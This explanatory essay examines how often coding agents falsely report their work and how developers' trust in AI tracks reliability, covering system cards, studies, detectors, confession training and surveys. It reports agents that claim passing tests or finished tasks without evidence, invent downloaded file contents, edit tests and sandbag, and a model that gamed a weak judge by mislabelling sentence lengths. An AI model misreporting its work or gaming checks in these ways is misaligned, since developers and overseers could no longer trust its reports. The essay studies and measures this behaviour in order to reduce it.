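A coding agent that has looked up the right function can still give a false account of what it did next. Training on programming facts does not cover such accounts, because neither documentation nor a package registry records whether an agent ran the tests, read a file or fixed the bug. Suppose an agent finishes work on the date-parsing code with this report:

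> I replaced `strptime()` with `fromisoformat()`, which has accepted a trailing Z since Python 3.11. All 42 tests pass.

The claim about version 3.11 can be checked against Python's documentation, and the answer is the same for everyone. The claim about the tests concerns a single run, so it is checked against the agent's own log, which records the files the agent opened, the edits it made and the output of its commands.

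A model can't learn this second kind of fact in advance, and it usually doesn't need to, because the evidence is in the text it has just worked through. A false report may therefore be a failure of honesty, not of knowledge, but that depends on the log:

| What the log shows | Status of "All 42 tests pass" |
|---|---|
| No test run | Unsupported, and the agent had no grounds for it |
| A final run with two failures | False, and the agent had the evidence |
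| 42 passes, then another edit | Unsupported for the final code, perhaps through an oversight |
| 42 passes on the final code, with no test of a string ending in Z | True, though the bug may remain |

Coding agents that wrongly claim success often have some evidence for it. In 184 of 300 cases that *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) counts as misses by coding agents, the last test run had passed and the closing message claimed success. Half of those passing runs used the project's own test suite. The rest used a narrower set of tests or a script the agent had written.

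### What the developers' own tests found

In 2025 the research group Transluce found OpenAI's o3 model claiming to have taken actions it hadn't. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with GPT-5, acknowledges that o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took.

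To reduce it, the company gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, training tasks that were partly or wholly impossible. A coding task might need network access that the model didn't have, or a browsing tool might return only errors. The company rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish the task.

Anthropic's test works differently. The model receives a ready-made transcript of a coding session with several failures that a user would probably miss, such as tests that didn't pass, and an open-ended request to summarise the work. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5, gives the rates of dishonest summaries in the last row:

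| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | o3: 47% | gpt-5-thinking: 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | o3: 61% | gpt-5-thinking: 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | o3: 87% | gpt-5-thinking: 9% |
| Ordinary conversations, as flagged by a program that reads the model's reasoning | o3: 4.8% | gpt-5-thinking: 2.1% |
| Summaries of a coding transcript | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Claude Fable 5: 4.6% |

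The first three tests closely resemble the tasks on which OpenAI trained the model, so its scores on them may make it look better than it is. On AbstentionBench, a broader test of whether a model declines questions it can't properly answer, the share of such questions it declined rose only from 44 to 53 per cent.

Anthropic's figures suggest a large improvement between two models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, from May, reportedly failed to disclose the problems in only 3.7 per cent of cases. But summarising a prepared transcript is easier than reporting on hours of one's own work. Anthropic has also released newer models since Fable 5, including Fable 5.2.

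Definitions can change these numbers more than training does. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes one impossible coding task on which the rate of covert actions fell from 57 to 2.1 per cent after the evaluators adopted a stricter definition of deception. OpenAI's later tests also covered more kinds of behaviour, including, for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, asking the user for unnecessary confirmation.

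A newer OpenAI figure covers real coding tasks from the company's employees. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, about 0.25 per cent of these tasks involved behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, a higher rate than for GPT-5.5. The figure includes making up research results, but it is not a rate of false reports, because it also includes uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service and might leave out minor false claims. A September 2026 revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a caution that applies to all such tests: seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

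### Reports from real projects

The rate looks much worse when researchers check every claim in reports from real sessions. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers agreed to record in public code repositories. They compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it. In 162 reports, or 37 per cent, at least one claim about the agent's work was false or went beyond what the records supported. Fifty-seven reports had three or more such claims.

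The definition includes honest overstatement, so agents did not necessarily lie in the 37 per cent of reports that met it. The sample comes from early adopters working on public code. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels.

Yang, He and colleagues also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims fit more than one category:

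| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done" |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when the directory listing showed 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent said a tool printed no completion message in a trial run, but the user had a trial run that contained one |
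| Evidence attributed to the wrong thing | 8.3% | An agent reported a new fix as deployed and healthy on the strength of a check on the old version |

Most of these agents had done real work, which makes their false claims harder to notice. The sample leaves out claims that no user questioned, so the true mix of errors may be different. Once a user objected, sorting out the problem typically took three more user turns.

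### Checking claims against the log

A checker has to read both the agent's log and its report. In a small pilot, *Truthgate* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, bugs to fix in Python projects where one test contradicted the others. In 12 of the 36 runs, the instructions didn't forbid editing the tests. A check based only on the agent's actions labelled nine of those 12 runs as false claims of completion, but in all nine the agent said it had edited the contradictory test. The agent hid no failures in the 36 runs, though with so few runs the true rate of hidden failures could still be as high as about 8 per cent.

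The opposite mistake is to accept any log entry that looks relevant. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that fail to download a file, invent its contents, save them and report success. A checker that looked only for the file would accept the report. *AgentSWE* (2026) found cases where agents reported that code worked or had passed verification when the final version had never been run. The checker therefore has to establish which version a test covered and whether anything changed afterwards.

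Yang, He and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra, guided by their categories, to extract each claim and check it against the records. It caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60 per cent when they simply asked the same model to find them. It wrongly flagged about 2.2 per cent of the faithful claims.

If a training reward required a report to have no flagged claims, that error rate would penalise some faithful reports. The test reports averaged about six claims. If the detector's mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one claim in about 13 per cent of entirely faithful reports of that length. A model could raise its reward by making fewer claims, or by learning which false claims the detector misses.

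Yang, He and colleagues suggest discouraging silence by comparing an overstated, an accurate and an overly cautious report on the same work. All three would get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one should get a high score for reporting. They have not yet tested whether training on such scores works.

### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI has tried training a model to report its own failures in a second output, which it calls a confession. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

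1. **Answer.** The model does the task, and its answer earns a reward for the usual qualities, such as correctness, helpfulness and style.
2. **Request.** A system message then asks for a confession about that answer.
3. **Report.** The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
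4. **Score.** A separate reward model judges how complete and accurate the confession is. It does not need labels that show whether the answer really complied.
5. **Train.** This reward applies only to the confession. Admitting a failure cannot lower the reward for the answer.

Because the last step separates the confession's reward from the answer's, a model that cheats can earn more by admitting it than by denying it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming problem so hard that an honest attempt has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50 per cent chance of fooling the reward model. The answer's reward therefore favours cheating. Suppose a denial in the confession also succeeds half the time, but an admission with evidence succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If each success earns 1, cheating and denying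 it earns 1.0 on average, while cheating and admitting it earns 1.4. If the model lost its reward for the answer by admitting the cheat, it would earn only 0.9, less than by denying it.

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including hallucination and cheating. On average, the chance that it broke an instruction and failed to confess was 4.4 per cent. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If it broke an instruction 20 per cent of the time, for example, it would have failed to confess to about one violation in five.

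Another experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the judge became worse at noticing violations in the answers. The model's confessions were scored by the same judge but became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly all the violations. This supports the idea that an admission is easier to verify than an answer, at least when the fault is as simple as a wrong word count.

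In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Training made the model more likely to name its misbehaviour as a failure to meet an objective, and changed little when the model had behaved well. Results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit why.

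The confession experiments were small, and confessions expose bad behaviour without preventing it. OpenAI found that the model sometimes admitted in its confession what it had hidden in its main answer, so a user who sees only the answer would still be misled. Most missed confessions occurred when the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. For example, a model that mistakes `parse_iso8601` for a real function could report in good faith that it had followed every instruction.

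A comment on the forum LessWrong, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, also objects that if a model confesses that everything is fine, verifying this is as hard as checking the original work. The commenter expects confessions to help with today's models but doubts this will last as models get better at predicting which false statements will be accepted. A log would make some claims easier to check, such as that the model ran the tests, but it would not show that a complicated program has no mistakes.

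### Would a reward based on documentation help?

Documentation could correct only a small part of the false reports. Of the 339 claims that Yang, He and colleagues classified, 17 (5 per cent) stated an incorrect rule about how a tool or program behaves. Better technical knowledge might also prevent some unsupported explanations of a bug's cause and some misread test results. For instance, one agent took a code checker's message "No fixes applied" to mean that the checker had found no problems. Even preventing every error of these three kinds would remove at most 63 of the 339 claims, or 19 per cent. Better knowledge of a library would not stop an agent from misreporting which repository had received its changes, for example.

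Results from existing models also suggest that the two abilities can vary separately. The rate of deception on impossible coding tasks was nearly two-thirds lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, but accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions answered from memory, was only 55 per cent, compared with 54 for o3. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a small test. OpenAI's coding agent Codex took a shortcut and reported the job as done in only two of 12 runs. But all six times a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted, Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction.

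None of these experiments measures transfer in either direction. OpenAI trained GPT-5 both to make fewer factual errors and to admit failed tasks. The share of claims in ordinary conversations that were wrong also fell, by 65 per cent, but the system card can't show whether one kind of training helped the other. The confession experiments included tests that provoke hallucinations, but the published results cover only whether the model admitted them, not whether its answers became more factual.

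Some transfer is plausible where both kinds of training reward the same behaviour. Shi and colleagues found that a model trained to refuse impossible mathematics problems also refused more unanswerable factual questions. Similarly, a factuality reward that gives credit for "I don't know" might make an agent more likely to write "I couldn't run the tests". The CodeSimpleQA reward gives no such credit, so there is less reason to expect this benefit from it.

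## Would more factual models earn developers' trust?

Developers use AI tools much more than they trust them. According to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), 84 per cent of respondents used AI tools for development or planned to, but 46 per cent did not trust the accuracy of the output, up from 31 per cent in 2024. In *Stack Overflow Survey*, Waters (2026) describes developers as using AI widely for drafts but doing the checking and debugging themselves.

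The 2026 results look like a dramatic recovery. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that more than 87 per cent of respondents had some trust in AI output, compared with 31 per cent the year before. But the two surveys measured different things. The 2025 results describe trust in accuracy, on a scale that ran from high trust to high distrust. In 2026 the question was how much people trusted AI output as part of their workflow, and most of the possible answers named a condition:

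| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

The first four rows add up to the 87 per cent. Someone who distrusts AI and therefore checks everything could truthfully choose the first answer, but would have counted as distrustful in 2025. So we can't tell from the two figures whether trust rose.

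Comparing 2024 with 2025 is also difficult because the 2025 survey added a neutral option, which Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) says changed the distribution of answers. This could account for some of the fall in trust, but it doesn't explain the rise in distrust well, because a neutral option should draw people away from both sides.

None of these surveys used a random sample. Fewer than half of the 30,903 respondents to the 2026 survey answered the trust question. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so its frequent users are more likely to take part. People who still go there for answers written by humans may be warier of AI than those who have stopped. The 2026 survey also dropped the question that identified developers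 by profession, which makes it harder to compare professional developers across years.

A more factual model won't necessarily earn more trust, because trust doesn't depend only on accuracy. In 2025, 56 per cent of respondents in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28 per cent in the United States and 22 per cent in Germany, although most developers worldwide were using OpenAI's models. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* reports that 49 per cent of daily users trusted AI that year, against 30 per cent of weekly users. Using AI may build trust, or people who trust it may use it more. Distrust also grew between 2024 and 2025 even though models improved at programming, possibly because developers were giving them harder work.

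### Why false answers are expensive

The case for factuality training starts with how hard it is to spot a false technical answer, and it doesn't depend on raising trust. In an early study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and found incorrect information in about 52 per cent of them. In a small user study, programmers still preferred ChatGPT's answers 35 per cent of the time and overlooked the false information 39 per cent of the time.

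The 52 per cent figure is out of date because the model is several generations old. The 39 per cent figure may stay relevant for longer because it depends partly on the readers. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment also accepted many wrong programs, even though they could run tests. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers, and 61 per cent agreed that AI often produces code that looks right but isn't reliable.

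A false answer can also spread. Suppose a developer believes that `fromisoformat()` accepts every ISO 8601 string and puts this in a comment. A colleague copies the function into another project, and later a coding agent reads the comment and writes more code that relies on it. Correcting the original answer would have taken a minute with the documentation. Now someone has to find every place that depends on it. (An invented package name can do worse damage, if an attacker has registered it.)

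Checking AI output also takes time. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers for its 2026 report. As the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports, 58 per cent said they had to spend more time reviewing code and other material from AI, and 42 per cent spent more time correcting or rewriting it. Among regular users, 76 per cent said that AI made coding and development faster, which suggests that many developers find the extra review worthwhile.

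JetBrains' figures don't show how much of the review time goes on factual errors. Reviewers also look for bad design, ordinary bugs and code that solves the wrong problem, and they would still have to do most of that work after factuality training. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 45 per cent complained that debugging AI-generated code takes a lot of time, but this figure doesn't separate the causes either. Both companies also recruit respondents partly from their own users. JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) describes weighting the responses to correct for this and acknowledges that some bias may remain.

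### One hundred questions

How much a more factual model helps a developer depends on what the developer does with its answers. Suppose two models are given the same 100 programming questions. Model A answers all of them, 90 correctly and 10 incorrectly. Model B answers 80 correctly and 2 incorrectly, and says it doesn't know the other 18.

Suppose that checking an answer takes 3 minutes, looking something up from scratch takes 10, and an error that nobody notices costs 60 minutes later on. If a model gives *w* wrong answers and abstains *a* times, the total cost in minutes is

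$$\text{without checks: } 60w + 10a$$

$$\text{with every answer checked: } 3(100-a) + 10(w+a)$$

The second formula assumes that a check always finds the error, after which the developer looks up the right answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer checks nothing | 600 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Developer checks every answer | 400 minutes | 446 minutes |

A developer who checks nothing loses half as much time with B as with A, but one who checks everything loses 46 minutes more with B. When the developer checks everything, A's errors do little harm, while B's abstentions require 18 look-ups.

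A check takes 3 minutes and saves 50 if the answer is wrong, so checking is worthwhile only if more than 3 in 50 answers, or 6 per cent, are wrong. A's error rate is 10 per cent, and B's is 2.4 per cent of the questions it answers. The fastest policy is to check every answer from A, for a total of 400 minutes, and none from B, for a total of 300. B therefore saves 100 minutes, but only for a developer who knows that it is reliable enough to use without checking.

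Real checks miss some errors, which favours B. If checks miss a share *m* of the errors, A takes 400 + 500*m* minutes and B takes 446 + 100*m*. B therefore takes less time whenever checks miss more than about 11.5 per cent of errors, even if the developer keeps checking everything. With the 39 per cent from Kabir and colleagues' user study, A takes 595 minutes and B takes 485. Checking A's answers would then save only 5 minutes over not checking them.

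The time an error takes to repair matters just as much. If a missed error takes less than 22.5 minutes to repair, A is the better model even without checks, because 18 look-ups take longer than repairing eight extra mistakes. A call to `parse_iso8601` is probably that quick to repair, since it fails the first time it runs and the error message names the missing function. A false claim about which strings `fromisoformat()` accepts can go unnoticed for months. Factuality training is worth more for claims like this, which are also harder to check automatically.

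The same time estimates can be applied to the AA-Omniscience results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, counting partly right answers as abstentions. A developer who checked nothing would spend about 1,420 minutes per 100 questions with Fable and about 670 with Carbon. Checking every answer would bring those totals to roughly 590 and 610 minutes. About 8 per cent of Carbon's attempted answers were wrong, so by these estimates even the more cautious model still needs checking. Everyday programming questions would probably produce fewer errors than this benchmark does.

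### Do rare errors make people careless?

Developers learn how reliable a model is partly by finding errors in its answers. A developer who checks 20 answers from model A has only a 12 per cent chance of finding no errors, compared with 61 per cent for model B. Many people using B would see 20 correct answers in a row and stop checking. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept more of a model's answers than its reliability justifies.

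Suppose a developer used to check everything from A and checks nothing after switching to B. With the times given above, the total still falls from 400 minutes to 300. But if each of B's two errors takes more than 110 minutes to deal with, the developer would have been better off staying with A. That could easily happen if training first removes the errors that take the least time to deal with. The remaining errors may be fewer, but more time-consuming and harder to notice. For example, a registry look-up catches an invented package name, but it doesn't catch a wrong claim about how a real package handles passwords.

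Some evidence suggests that AI help can weaken the understanding people need to catch such errors. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) describes a trial by Anthropic with 52 engineers, mostly junior, who knew Python but had not used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Those who could use an AI assistant to write two features scored an average of 50 per cent in a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and were not significantly faster. Participants who asked for explanations understood more than those who handed over the whole task, but the trial can't show that asking caused the difference because participants chose how to work. Anthropic also did not vary the assistant's accuracy, so the trial can't show how accuracy affects understanding.

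People can also misjudge how much AI is helping them. Libnanews describes a 2025 experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards still believed it had made them faster. METR has since found signs of a speed-up with newer tools, but considers the data unreliable, partly because some developers now refuse to work without AI. Although the slowdown may not apply to current tools, the developers' mistaken belief is more relevant to trust, because a developer who decides by feel when to stop checking a model's output could make a similar mistake.

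Even so, overreliance is a weak argument for keeping models less factual. Developers already skip checks on models they don't trust. In Sonar's survey, 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). A developer who won't check either way loses 300 minutes with model B and 600 with model A. A better response to overreliance is to keep checks in place where a mistake would be serious, however rare it is, and to automate them where possible.

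Developers don't seem to rely on AI alone, at least when they are learning. In February 2026, Stack Overflow surveyed almost 900 of its users with a questionnaire designed with OpenAI. Only 1 per cent used only AI for learning, and 58 per cent used both AI and technical documentation. The survey was small and again drew on the company's own users, and people may be more careful when learning than when trying to finish a task.

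### Doubt can be worth more than silence

Models A and B may have the same knowledge. Suppose they give identical answers to the 82 questions that B attempts, with 2 errors. A guesses on the other 18, where B abstains, and gets 10 right and 8 wrong, which brings A's totals to 90 right and 10 wrong.

If A marks those 18 answers as uncertain, a developer who checks only those spends 54 minutes on checks, 80 on looking up the eight wrong ones, and 120 on the two unnoticed errors. The total of 254 minutes is less than for B under either policy, although A's answers are no more accurate than before. Each check takes 3 minutes, and more than half of the marked answers turn out to be right. Given these times, a marked guess is better than an abstention if its chance of being correct is above 30 per cent.

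This is an argument for calibration, and a factuality reward doesn't necessarily provide it. Under the 0-or-1 reward that Yang and colleagues used, a confident wrong answer and a hesitant wrong answer both earn 0. Training has no reason to make the model's tone match its chances. A reward can do this if the model states its confidence as a number *c* between 0 and 1 and loses

$$(c - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. If the model is right with probability *p*, its average loss is smallest when *c* equals *p*. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time loses 0.40 on average if it always claims certainty, and 0.24 if it says 60 per cent.

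As well as being calibrated, a model has to give doubtful answers a lower probability of being right than the others. A model that gave every one of A's answers a 90 per cent chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated over the 100 questions, but the developer wouldn't know which ones to check.

### What a source adds

Cited sources make checks quicker. If a link to the right documentation page cuts a check from 3 minutes to 1, checking everything from A takes 200 minutes instead of 400. That is less time than B takes with or without checks, even if B's answers have links too. On these numbers, making answers easier to verify saves more time than making them more accurate.

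In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 78.7 per cent of developers considered it important or very important to have sources when judging code or technical answers from AI, according to the Japanese technology site @IT (2026). Stack Overflow's headline figure of 93 per cent also includes those who thought it only "somewhat important". The company has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells AI developers access to its collection of human answers.

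It is less clear how often people follow the links. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64 per cent said they visited the site less for simple questions, and 16 per cent said they visited more to check the source of an AI answer. Some may check elsewhere, such as in official documentation. But a link can reassure a reader who never opens it. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred responses with links that didn't work, so training on people's preferences could teach a model to add references that look good but don't support its answers.

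Factuality training could help here by treating the citation as another claim to check, since a source saves time only if it supports the statement next to it. A program can test whether the page exists and covers the right version of the library, and a model can judge whether the passage supports the answer. For the date question, a link to the Python 3.10 documentation would fail if the answer was about version 3.11. Training on these checks would combine the two approaches.

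### How much trust would be right?

Developers lose time when their trust in a model doesn't match its reliability. A developer who trusts model A enough to skip the checks spends 600 minutes instead of 400, and one who distrusts model B and checks everything spends 446 minutes instead of 300. A campaign to make developers more trusting would help the second developer but harm the first.

From this point of view, the answers to the 2026 survey look fairly sensible. Nearly half of the respondents trust AI where they can easily verify the result, and very few trust it with important decisions. Their use of it is similar. When developing with AI, 67 per cent generate code in areas they already know and 61 per cent debug, but only 20 per cent deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems with it. In TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, Stack Overflow's chief executive,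 Prashanth Chandrasekar, calls developers' scepticism a "critical safeguard" now that agents do more work on their own.

How much a developer should trust a model also depends on their experience. In JetBrains' survey, 60 per cent of developers with one or two years' experience thought AI's solutions were slightly or clearly better than their own, compared with 47 per cent of those with at least 16 years. The beginners may well be right about that, but they are less likely to recognise a false claim about a library, so they have more reason both to use the model and to check its answers.

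Developers need error rates for the work they do if their trust is to follow reliability. A single score for a whole model is a poor substitute when its results vary between programming languages, and it is little guide to whether the agent will report its own work truthfully. A team could keep its own record of how many answers it checked and how many were wrong for each library or type of task. With a model like B, this would take many checks, because even 50 checked answers without an error would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6 per cent, the point at which checking becomes worthwhile.
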